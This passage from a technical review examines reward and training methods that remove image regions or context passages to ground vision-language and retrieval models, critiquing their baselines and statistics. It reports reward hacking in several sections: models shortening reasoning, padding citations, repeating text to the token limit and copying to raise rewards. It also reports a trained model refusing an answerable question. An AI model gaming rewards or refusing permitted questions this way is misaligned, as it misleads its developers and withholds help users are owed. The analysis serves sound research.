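The example is also puzzling because two rollouts that both answer "4" should have the same margin, since the final answer is the only part of a rollout that appears in $s(\Omega)$. Their rewards can differ only if the calculation also includes the text each rollout wrote before its answer. That text could hide the answer's dependence on the image, which the method is meant to measure. After the words "one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare", the answer "4" remains likely even when the wheels disappear from the image, so a rollout that counts carefully could get a low margin.

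Wording seems to affect the reward too. In one of the paper's examples, three rollouts conclude that one framed picture lacks a yellow border. The rollout with the phrase "blue and white frame" gets 0.68, while two with "blue patterned border" in almost identical sentences get 0.33 and 0.23. GRPO can train on these differences, but they don't show that one rollout used the image more than another.

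Even so, the margin contains information about the evidence. Its average fell from 0.268 to 0.015 when the researchers replaced the relevant box with a random object's box. On 500 counting questions, hiding the relevant region lowered the answer's probability more than hiding the control regions did in 63.4% of cases, compared with 40.4% when the image was blank. The margin is still a noisy signal, since it points the wrong way for more than a third of counting questions.

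The choice of replacement made a modest difference. The researchers measured how well the model's reaction distinguished relevant regions from others, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averages of neighboring tokens scored 0.669, zeros 0.641 and random noise 0.629. This order fits the out-of-distribution problem, since the averages are probably the most similar to the model's training data.

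### Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer

A variant of Evidence-RL averaged the margin over every token of the reasoning. Words such as "so" and "that's" depend little on the image, so a model can raise its average by omitting them. On counting questions, reasoning averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the margin covered only the answer. When asked how many beds were in a picture, the model wrote only "The beds" before answering "2".

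This variant had a much higher reward during training (0.259 against −0.009) but a slightly smaller average gain on the benchmarks (10.6 points against 11.3). The reward rose partly because the responses were shorter. Scoring only the final answer prevents the model from raising its reward by trimming the reasoning.

The standard version may still train the model to depend too much on the image. When given a blank image and asked whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces, the trained model replied that it could not determine this from the image. The original model answered correctly. The question can be answered without an image, but *Evidence-RL* presents the refusal as the intended behavior.

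### Were the retrained baselines sound?

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Evidence-RL raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1. To isolate the effect of the margin, the researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same 15,314 examples with several methods, including VPPO, a 2025 method that adjusts training according to how much each token depends on the image. The table includes two of the benchmarks: MMMU, which has college-level questions, and VLMsAreBlind, which tests simple visual perception.

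| Training | Average of nine | MMMU | VLMsAreBlind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 66.2 | 46.4 |
| Correctness only | 61.2 | 36.0 | 72.9 |
| VPPO | 60.7 | 37.3 | 73.0 |
| PAPO | 41.1 | 33.2 | 70.0 |
| Evidence-RL | 73.8 | 75.7 | 73.1 |

These baselines look unsound. Rewarding correct answers cut the MMMU score almost in half, which suggests a fault in training or evaluation rather than a normal effect of the reward. The PAPO model fell into repetitive loops, and 58% of its responses hit the 24,000-token limit. PAPO is known to collapse when $\gamma$ is too high, especially in larger models, but *Evidence-RL* does not report the $\gamma$ it used or whether it included the entropy penalties. It also describes VPPO inconsistently, as based on attention in one place and on altered images in another.

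The untrained model's scores are also suspicious. Its 46.44 on VLMsAreBlind exactly matches the score listed for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and even the looping PAPO model reached 70. On Qwen3-VL-8B, where the untrained scores look more plausible, Evidence-RL's average gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 11.3 on Qwen3.5-9B. The paper has a correctness-only comparison only for Qwen3.5-9B, so the only controlled evidence that the margin helps comes from this doubtful experiment.

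### EVAN's wrong answers from masked images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, use the ablated image to generate responses instead of scoring them. Their method, EVAN, begins by finding questions that depend on the image. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token of a correct response, each question's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ell(v) - \ell(v_{blank})}{-\ell(v_{blank})}.$$

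If the image raises this average from −2.0 to −0.5, the score is 0.75. EVAN selects 20% of the training questions, favoring high scores but keeping a mixture of subjects. It then blacks out the half of each image's patches that affect the score most. During training, it takes these steps for each selected question:

1. The model answers the question eight times with the clean image, as in ordinary DAPO.
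2. It also answers two or four times with the masked image.
3. EVAN picks one of the wrong answers to the masked image at random.
4. It discards this answer if it is longer than every clean-image response, or if the clean image makes it no more likely than the least likely of them.
5. Otherwise, training makes the answer less likely given the clean image.

The idea resembles DPO with rejected responses from damaged images, but EVAN checks that the rejected answer is wrong. It also limits the penalty to the smallest advantage, in absolute size, among the clean-image responses. For example, when six of eight clean-image responses are correct, a wrong clean-image answer has an advantage of −1.73, while the masked-image answer has −0.58. Training became unstable without this limit or without the filters.

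The filters address a problem in Hong and Quan's work, where training may have penalized honest remarks about a missing image. Of the candidate answers, 17.1% passed. GPT-5.5 checked 250 accepted answers and found no refusals or descriptions of the mask. Among 100 answers that the likelihood filter had rejected, GPT-5.5 found 10 that described the mask and 30 with broken text.

EVAN raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 50.3 to 51.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 56.5 to 57.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version, and from 71.9 to 73.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers varied the image used for the extra answers on the smallest model:

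| Image used for the extra answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra answers (DAPO) | 50.3 |
| Clean image | 50.7 |
| Random half of the patches masked | 50.8 |
| Fully black image | 50.9 |
| Most influential half masked | 51.6 |

Extra wrong answers to the clean image accounted for 0.4 points of the 1.3-point gain. Random masks and black images added almost nothing more, so most of the apparent benefit came from choosing the right patches. Random masks worked better in PAPO, but PAPO uses masks to create a difference in probability, while EVAN needs them to produce a believable mistake.

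The gaps in this table may not exceed the noise between training runs. Liu and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about 0.2 points, but they calculated them by sampling answers eight times from one trained model, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again. If repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a gap of 0.8 points could easily arise by chance.

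Other changes to EVAN had effects of the same size. Selecting 30% of the questions instead of 20% lowered the average by 0.8 points, and selecting them purely by score brought it back to 50.3. The researchers also used these benchmarks to compare settings, which favors the setting they present as best. Three models improved by similar amounts, so the overall gain is more credible than the advantage of targeted masks, which depends on single runs of one model.

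A separate test on pictures with altered colors or sizes gives more direct evidence about grounding, because the correct answers contradict what the model would predict from its training. EVAN raised accuracy on this test from 81.6% to 85.0%, and nearly all of the improvement came from questions about size.

### Why the results for PAPO and VPPO conflict

*Evidence-RL* and the EVAN experiments rank two earlier methods, PAPO and VPPO, differently. *Evidence-RL* reports averages of 63.8 for PAPO and 63.5 for VPPO, using released 7-billion-parameter models. In the EVAN experiments, Liu and colleagues report 57.0 for VPPO, 56.5 for their own DAPO model and 56.2 for PAPO. On Qwen3-VL-8B, VPPO scored 71.2, below DAPO's 71.9.

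The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. PAPO's lead over VPPO in *Evidence-RL* comes mainly from counting, where it scores 5 points higher, and spatial questions, where it scores 3 points higher. Liu and colleagues' nine benchmarks are mostly mathematical and include no dedicated counting test, although PAPO helped most with counting in its original experiments.

The disagreement about whether PAPO beats DAPO has a clearer explanation. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues share seven benchmarks, and their averages on those are:

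| Model | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 3 billion parameters | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| PAPO, 3 billion parameters | 50.8 | 51.1 |
| DAPO, 7 billion parameters | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| PAPO, 7 billion parameters | 58.9 | 58.9 |

The PAPO scores nearly match, so differences in testing can't explain much. PAPO's advantage disappears against Liu and colleagues' stronger DAPO baselines. Both teams trained the same starting models on the same dataset for two epochs, yet their 3-billion-parameter DAPO models differ by 3.3 points. That gap is more than twice EVAN's gain, though it reflects differences in training settings as well as chance.

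### When GRPO cancels the evidence signal

An ablation score can also have no effect because of how GRPO calculates advantages. In *VISEXMEM*, Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) trained a model to judge whether an image supports each claim in a caption. They wanted its judgments to depend on the relevant region, so they measured how much more the model reacted when they hid that region than when they hid a random one of similar size and shape. Every rollout for the same image and claim has the same score, so if the score were added to each reward as a bonus, it would disappear when GRPO subtracts the group average.

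Giving the bonus only to correct answers doesn't solve the problem. Roy and colleagues tried this with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus of up to 0.3. In a group with three correct answers and one wrong one, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73 whether each correct answer earns 1 or 1.3. Normalization removes the size of the gap between rewards whenever a group contains only two reward values. If the group also contains a third value, for output in an invalid format, the bonus has a small effect.

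The results fit this explanation. A further round of GRPO with the bonus changed the 9-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks only from 70.4 to 70.5. The final method, which removes the evidence signal from the reward and trains it as a separate loss, reached 73.4. But it also revisited more examples from earlier training, and without that repetition the average was 68.2, so the separate loss alone doesn't explain the whole improvement.

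The same problem limits Evidence-RL on yes-or-no questions, where rollouts often give identical answers. For questions about whether an object is present, every rollout had the same reward in 79% of groups. PAPO avoids the problem because its divergence is a separate term in the objective. EVAN avoids it by assigning an advantage to the extra answer after calculating the other answers' advantages.

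Another solution is to let each rollout obtain different evidence. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-3D*, trained a model to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes. In each rollout, the model writes a query and chooses one of four tools, which return likely objects, their coordinates, their direction from the viewer, or a cropped picture. The reward measures how much the returned evidence $e_i$ helps predict the correct answer $y^*$:

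$$EG_i = \ell(y^* \mid x, a_i, e_i) - \ell(y^* \mid x, a_i, \text{placeholder}).$$

Here $x$ is the question and any description of the viewer's situation, $a_i$ is the request to the tool, and $\ell$ is again the average log-probability per token. For a question about what lies at two o'clock, directions should help more than a list of objects, so the score varies within the group. Hu and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of both terms because reasoning written after seeing the evidence could reveal the answer even when the placeholder hides the evidence. *Evidence-RL* may have this problem.

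Qwen3-VL-4B trained with rewards for correctness and format scored 62.6 on MSQA, a benchmark of questions about such scenes. Adding the evidence reward raised the score to 63.2. Making some rollouts use neglected tools instead raised it to 64.7, and doing both raised it to 65.7. The evidence reward had a larger effect on a stricter test that requires every question about an object to be answered correctly, where it alone raised the score from 22.9 to 25.4.

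The full method's MSQA score depended on the choice of placeholder. Replacing the placeholder with random tokens lowered the score from 65.7 to 62.2, and replacing it with evidence from a different tool lowered it to 21.2, below the 58.1 that the model scored before reinforcement learning. Evidence from another tool may also support the correct answer, or point to a wrong one, so comparing the original evidence with it no longer measures what the original evidence contributed.

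Hu and colleagues also edited the returned evidence so that the correct answer changed. Accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4% for the model without reinforcement learning, but only from 56.8% to 55.9% for the fully trained model. Irrelevant edits had almost no effect on either model. The trained model had therefore learned to follow the evidence when it changed, though this test doesn't separate the effect of the evidence reward from the effect of the other training.

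## Removing text context to train citation and faithfulness

A model given a document can still answer from memory, just as a vision-language model can answer from its language prior. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt and often has the model cite them. Readers use the citations to check the answer, but a citation does not prove that the answer came from the cited text.

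*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies text that caused the model to write it. An external checker can test for support. For example, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a model when a separate entailment model judged that the cited passages implied the sentence. Removing the cited text instead tests whether it affected what the model wrote, and this requires no external checker.

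### How SelfCite scores a citation

In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues number every sentence of a document $C$. The model writes its answer as a series of statements, each followed by the numbers of the sentences it cites. To score the citation $E$ for a statement $r$, the method keeps the statement fixed and computes its probability in different contexts:

1. Delete the cited sentences from the document. The fall in log-probability is the necessity score, $\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$.
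2. Keep only the cited sentences. The change in log-probability is the sufficiency score, $\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$.
3. Add the two scores.

The term $\log p(r \mid C)$ appears once with each sign, so it cancels:

$$R(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The reward is high when the statement is likely given the cited sentences alone and unlikely given the rest of the document. The question and the model's earlier statements stay in the prompt, so they also affect these probabilities. If an earlier statement already contains the fact, removing the fact's source changes the probability less.

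### Selecting citations and building preference pairs

For each statement, SelfCite samples ten candidate citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. It discards candidates that cite more than 384 tokens, unless they cite only one sentence. In one example, the winning candidate cited the three correct sentences and scored 0.578. Another candidate missed one of them, added an irrelevant sentence and still scored 0.547.

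To avoid this sampling for every answer, Chuang and colleagues trained the model on the results. They generated answers for 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. The rejected response was the original answer, and the chosen response was the same answer with the selected citations, so the two differed only in their citations. The researchers used SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and so leaves more memory for long documents.

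The experiments started from LongCite-8B, a model already fine-tuned to write citations, and tested it on LongBench-Cite, which covers five datasets of questions and summaries. GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement (recall) and whether each citation is relevant (precision). The F1 score combines the two.

| Method | Average citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
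| Best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| SimPO training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| SimPO training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 | 88.8 |

Training raised the benchmark score as much as sampling had, and the correctness of the answers barely changed. However, the benchmark measures whether the cited sentences support the answer, so the higher score does not show that the citations identify the sentences the model used.

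Longer citations explain some of the improvement. On HotpotQA, one of the five datasets, selecting the best of ten candidates raised F1 from 64.1 to 68.8. A 256-token cap kept citations about as short as the original model's and preserved about half of the gain, with an F1 of 66.4. Always choosing the longest candidate raised F1 only to 65.1.

Length mattered more in training. With the padded rejected citations described earlier, F1 on HotpotQA reached 71.5. Without the padding, it fell to 60.5, below the untrained model, and citations grew to 152.9 tokens. Padding only partly solved the problem. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 still produced citations of 195.2 tokens and an F1 of 64.4.

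### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose sentences A and B both give the year a bridge opened, and sentence X is about something else. The model states the correct year with probability 0.90 if it sees A, B or both, and 0.05 if it sees neither. These invented numbers give the following scores:

| Cited sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.89 | 0 | 2.89 |
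| A, B and X | 2.89 | 0 | 2.89 |
| X | 0 | −2.89 | −2.89 |

Citing A is enough for a reader, but it earns no necessity score because B still supports the answer after A is removed. The necessity score alone therefore can't distinguish A from the irrelevant X. The sufficiency score can, which is a good reason to combine them. But the combined reward is still higher when every copy of a fact is cited, and in this example adding X doesn't lower it. Only the cap limits such additions. When Chuang and colleagues removed it, citations grew from 93.4 to 121.9 tokens and F1 fell slightly.

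ContextCite handles copies somewhat better, giving each of two copies half the credit instead of none. It deletes random subsets of the sentences, records the probability of the response each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response using a weight for each sentence. The two probabilities in this example differ by 5.14 in log-odds, so a sentence that was the only source of the year would get a weight of about 5.14, leaving aside a penalty that shrinks the weights. With two copies, including A helps only when B is missing, which happens in half of the subsets, so A and B each get about 2.57.

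In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found copies of the evidence in 19.5% of test questions about long documents with charts and tables, often because a sentence repeated a value from a chart. When a copy was present, the text block that the benchmark lists as evidence received only about a third of its usual ContextCite score.

They also tested whether answers depend on the evidence by covering it with a gray box or, for a text model, replacing it with a mask. On questions whose evidence had copies, between 41% and 56% of each model's correct answers stayed correct when they masked only the listed evidence but became wrong when they masked every copy. They had only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was clear in all four models. In three models, masking the copies found by an automatic search produced 78% of the effect of masking all the annotated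 ones. Masking every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but it cannot show which copy the model read.

### When the model already knows the fact

Now suppose that only sentence A gives the year, but the model already knows the year from training. The probability of the correct year is 0.98 with A and 0.97 without it. Citing A earns $\ln(0.98/0.97) \approx 0.01$, and citing X earns about −0.01. A slight effect of wording could reverse that order, so a preference pair built from these rewards would train the model on noise.

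A model can read a passage and still show a small contrast. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have used its memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B could state the correct value without any passage in 220 cases, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of them. Training that penalized low dependence would therefore penalize many answers for which the model read the passage.

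Abbas and colleagues then tested how well various scores identify the claims that came from memory. The table gives the average AUC across six models, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Contrast at the disputed value, with and without all passages | 0.79 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| Largest effect of removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Necessity | 0.59 |
| Entailment checker | 0.51 |

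Measuring the contrast at the disputed value works better than averaging it over a sentence, because most words in the sentence carry no information about the source. But even this score mainly detects whether the model could make a claim without the passages. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could make without them, the score's AUC was only 0.65.

Redundancy also affected the researchers' own experiment. They first edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original value in a title and appear to answer from memory. This error roughly doubled the measured rates.

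Redundancy and prior knowledge are easy to confuse because removing a passage changes little in either case. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a rule that attributes a passage's content to the model's prior knowledge if removing the passage causes less than an equal share of the total drop. If a document contains two copies of one fact and a third passage that matters on its own, the rule would label both copies as prior knowledge.

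Removal scores can be useful training data even if they fail on some questions. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a model trained only to predict the effect of removing one piece of context at a time. Its predictions agreed with human-marked evidence more often than the removal scores did, and it still found the evidence when there were copies of it or the answering model didn't need the context. Presumably it learned what evidence looks like from the questions on which removal works.

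### Context-aware decoding

When memory and a passage disagree, a model may follow its memory. In an example from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, the language model LLaMA receives a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answers that the country has won two. Context-aware decoding corrects this without training. It works like visual contrastive decoding, but it removes a passage $c$ instead of damaging an image:

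$$p_{CAD}(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid x)\big].$$

$x$ is the question and the text so far. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries and $\alpha = 1$ for tasks where the context conflicts with the model's memory. They tested the method on Natural Questions, which pairs questions with documents that contain the answer, and on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in each document with a random name. They also used MemoTrap, where the model has to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

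| Test | LLaMA-30B | With the contrast | FLAN-T5-11B | With the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

These gains are more convincing than those of visual contrastive decoding. The baseline always picks the most likely token, so a sharper distribution alone would not change its answers. On NQ-Swap, the model also cannot get the expected answer from memory.

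FLAN-T5, already trained to follow instructions, gained much less and lost three points on the original documents. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to earlier training on Natural Questions. Their explanation fits the problem of prior knowledge, because subtracting the model's memory removes support for a correct answer when memory and the document agree. Following the context also counts as success on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, even when the document is false.

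### Context-free text as rejected responses

A model can also learn to avoid text that it would write without the source. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) applies this to summaries and table descriptions. In one example, a patient's record lists "antibiotics". A description that says "amoxicillin" is plausible, since doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia, but the record doesn't support it.

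SCOPE builds its rejected responses from a mixture of two models:

1. Fine-tune a language model on half of the training examples.
2. For each remaining example, write a new text token by token. With probability $\alpha$, take the next token from the original model, which sees only the text so far. Otherwise, take it from the fine-tuned model, which also sees the source.
3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO, with the dataset's reference text as the chosen response and the mixed text as the rejected one.

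The table compares Llama-2-7B results for SCOPE, ordinary fine-tuning on all the examples, and context-aware decoding. ToTTo contains tables, XSum contains news articles, and PubMed contains medical papers. The first three rows measure how well the source supports the generated text, and the last measures word overlap with the reference summaries.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Context-aware decoding | SCOPE |
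|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo, support | 46.4 | 46.3 | 51.9 |
| XSum, support | 56.3 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| PubMed, support | 46.9 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| XSum, word overlap | 34.9 | 33.7 | 27.6 |

In 125 comparisons on ToTTo, human judges found SCOPE's description more faithful in 40.0% and the fine-tuned model's in 15.2%; the rest were ties. The large fall in word overlap with XSum's summaries is harder to interpret. Duong and colleagues suggest that the model avoids irrelevant content. But copying more from the article would also make the model's summaries better supported and reduce their overlap with XSum's, which are highly abstract.

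If $\alpha$ is too high, the rejected text has little to do with the source and the model can easily tell it from the reference. The DPO loss then falls quickly, but the results are about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Favero and colleagues' captions written without an image were also too easy to reject at first. If $\alpha$ is too low, the rejected text is so similar to the reference that training makes both less likely, and the model starts to repeat itself. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

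Artificial errors can also hurt performance when they don't resemble the model's own. When Chuang and colleagues made rejected citations by randomly shifting the cited sentence numbers, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 41.6.

SCOPE's mixture has a similar weakness. Its rejected texts switch between two models mid-sentence, while people wrote most of the chosen ones, so the model being trained could lower the loss by avoiding awkward transitions. Comparing the mixed text with text from the fine-tuned model alone would remove part of this difference, but that text may also contain unsupported claims.

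### Removing a document as a reinforcement learning reward

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use document removal as a reward for GRPO. Each training question comes with a set of documents $D$, and labels identify the supporting ones, $D^+$. For each rollout $y$, they remove the supporting documents one at a time and keep the largest drop:

$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log p(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log p(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}).$$

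The reward is $\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T}$ for a response of $T$ tokens, or zero if $\mathcal{E}(y)$ is below a threshold. Different rollouts contain different text, so the reward usually varies within a group and GRPO doesn't cancel it. A response would still get little reward for a fact that appears in two documents. The training questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require several documents, so such repetition may be less common than in ordinary search results.

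A combined version rescales the removal reward to between 0 and 1 within each group and multiplies it by correctness. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, for models that reason before answering and models that answer directly.

| Model | Before GRPO | Correctness reward | Removal reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 72.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
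| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 80.3 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 77.6 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

The removal reward did at least as well as the correctness reward in every row of Tan and colleagues' table, even though it doesn't check answers. On PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to prevent models from answering from memory, they report a lead of more than three points in every comparison, but their table shows leads over the correctness reward of only 0.0 to 3.6 points.

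A model can also exploit this reward. Without a correction for length, the model wrote long, repetitive answers until it reached the token limit. Dividing the reward by $T$ stopped this but slowed learning, so dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ was the compromise. Document numbers also earned high rewards, although a model can mention "Doc 2" without using its contents.

Copying is another likely shortcut, because a sentence copied word for word from a document is far more probable when the document is in context. Copying can also raise rewards from external checkers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), GRPO training on such a reward raised it to 98.9, near its maximum. Meanwhile, the share of copied text nearly doubled, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact-match accuracy fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

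Multiplying by correctness helps, but a correct answer that the model already knew may still receive no more reward than a wrong one, because the rescaling gives zero to the rollout with the smallest removal effect in each group. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with false documents. If the only supporting document is wrong, removing it makes the true answer more likely, so that answer has a negative $\mathcal{E}(y)$ and receives no reward.

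## Removing evidence to teach a model when not to answer

Suppose a user asks what year a bridge opened, and only one sentence of the attached document gives the year. If a researcher deletes that sentence, the question stays the same, but the correct response changes from the year to a refusal. The two prompts and their correct responses form a matched pair.

A model that decides from the question alone refuses both versions with the same probability $p$. Its average loss on the decision to refuse or answer is

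$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big],$$

which is at least 0.69 for any $p$. To do better, the model has to detect a difference between the two documents. Ideally it detects the missing evidence, but it could also use the document's length, its topic or a gap left by the deletion.

SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading-comprehension dataset, instead adds questions written to be unanswerable from the passage. This has the advantage of leaving the passage intact, so there is no removal trace. But *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) points out that unanswerable questions in such benchmarks have no matched answerable version. Their wording may therefore differ from that of answerable questions, and a model could learn which kinds of question to refuse without checking the passage.

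### Whether the deletion removes the answer

Majmudar and Filatova tested the effect of deleting one example from puzzles, using 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The researchers deleted either a random example or the one whose loss would affect the most questions. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, one example contains the only occurrence of *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example that some question required.

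Three models were instructed to write "N/A" when the examples were insufficient, but they rarely did. Across 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on two, Gemini 3 Flash on six and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Excluding puzzles that a model had also abstained on in their original form, the counts were zero, two and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so its abstentions did not correspond to how badly the deletions damaged the puzzles. These figures count whole puzzles and may miss refusals on single questions.

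The models also continued to answer correctly. Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after a deletion that Gemini itself classified as making the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini may have memorized the published puzzle or learned some Cherokee in training. But Majmudar and Filatova's measure treats each written word as a unit, and they acknowledge that a solver might reconstruct a missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. Training a model to refuse in such cases would penalize valid reasoning.

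### Grading the evidence

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, use four contexts per question instead of two. Their questions come from three datasets that require combining several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. The contexts are:

- **C0:** unrelated or weakly related text.
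- **C1:** partial evidence, such as the director's name without the birthplace.
- **C2:** just enough evidence to answer.
- **C3:** the same evidence with extra support or harmless distractors.

The model learns to abstain on C0 and C1 and to answer on C2 and C3. For each context $i$, the method compares the probability of the beginning of the answer $a$ with that of the abstention marker $r$:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid x_i) - \log p(r \mid x_i).$$

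Here $x_i$ is the prompt with that context. Training adds the penalty $\max(0, s_1 + m) + \max(0, m - s_2)$ to the usual loss to push the score below $-m$ on C1 and above $m$ on C2. Other terms discourage the score from dropping between C2 and C3 and discourage refusals on ordinary answerable questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,400 questions with 9,600 contexts and compared it with three baselines trained on the same questions. The first learned only from C2 and C3. The second, adapted from SEAL, learned to produce a rejection token on C0 and C1 and used that token's probability during decoding. The third, adapted from R-Tuning, learned to decide whether it was sure before answering.

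| Training | First answers at C2 | Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions | Refusals of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded evidence | 80.7% | 9.5% | 23.4% |
| Rejection token | 78.1% | 10.1% | 23.6% |
| Sure or unsure | 41.2% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| Sufficient contexts only | 0% | 77.8% | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from simply including insufficient contexts. The graded method's lead over the rejection token is small and comes from a single training run. The graded method was also less stable when extra evidence appeared. On C3, it kept answering without a large drop in score for 71.9% of questions, compared with 90.4% for the rejection token.

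A model could learn to answer whenever the context is long enough, because C2 contains a fact that C1 lacks and so may usually be longer. Sato and colleagues report no control for this. Padding C1 with irrelevant sentences would remove that clue.

### Judging the topic instead of the evidence

The main shortcut a model can learn is to check whether a passage is on the right topic instead of whether it contains the answer. If a researcher replaces the evidence with random passages, the model can lower the loss by refusing whenever no passage is on the question's topic. This would fail in ordinary use, because search systems usually return passages on the right topic even when none contains the answer.

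In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of passages matters, using 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each answerable prompt contained the supporting passage and nine others, and each unanswerable prompt contained ten passages without the evidence. The researchers tested four existing models, which they had not trained to refuse, on both kinds of prompt. The table shows how often the models refused the unanswerable prompts.

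| How the passages were chosen | Correct refusals |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe, an older method based on word meanings | 90.0% |
| Contriever, which compares whole passages by meaning | 76.8% |
| BM25, which looks for shared words | 74.0% |
| Nomic, which also compares passages by meaning | 73.8% |

A test with random passages would therefore have greatly overstated how well these models recognize missing evidence. But with BM25 passages, the models still attempted an answer 75.0% of the time when the supporting passage was present and at most 26.0% when it was absent, so they were not judging by topic alone.

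Even with related passages, topic may be a clue to whether the answer is present. Franzone and colleagues excluded all other passages from the same part of the legal manual as the supporting passage, because a neighboring passage might have contained the answer. The supporting passage was then the only one on its exact subject, so a model could detect a close match in topic instead of finding the answer. A stricter test would keep the neighboring passages and check by hand that none of them answers the question.

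Franzone and colleagues turned the responses into preference pairs for training reward models, which introduced response length as another shortcut. When the evidence was missing, the preferred refusals were about 12 tokens long and the rejected answers about 104. DPO on the original pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy at choosing the better response only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When they rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, accuracy reached 81.8%. The test data also contained rewritten refusals, so familiarity with their style may explain part of this gain.

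A version trained on the rewritten legal pairs and a general dataset provides better evidence. On held-out pairs from the general dataset, it preferred the refusal in 78.0% of cases with insufficient context, up from 30.0%, and the answer in 93.0% of cases with sufficient context, up from 74.4%. A bias towards refusing could not produce both improvements.

### Making the two contexts harder to tell apart

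In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the topic shortcut when they build the data. For each question, several search methods each retrieve five passages. To make an answerable prompt, they replace the lowest-ranked passages with any supporting ones that the search missed. To make an unanswerable one, they replace the supporting passages with distractors. Both kinds of prompt contain five passages, and the passages they keep are often on topic.

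GRACE then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to either quote its evidence or declare the passages insufficient. If it declares them insufficient, it can still offer an answer from memory. The model receives a reward of 0.5 for a valid format and another 1 for choosing correctly between quoting and declaring. When the evidence is sufficient, it receives more reward for matching the reference evidence and answer. This lets the model share what it already knows without presenting it as supported by the passages.

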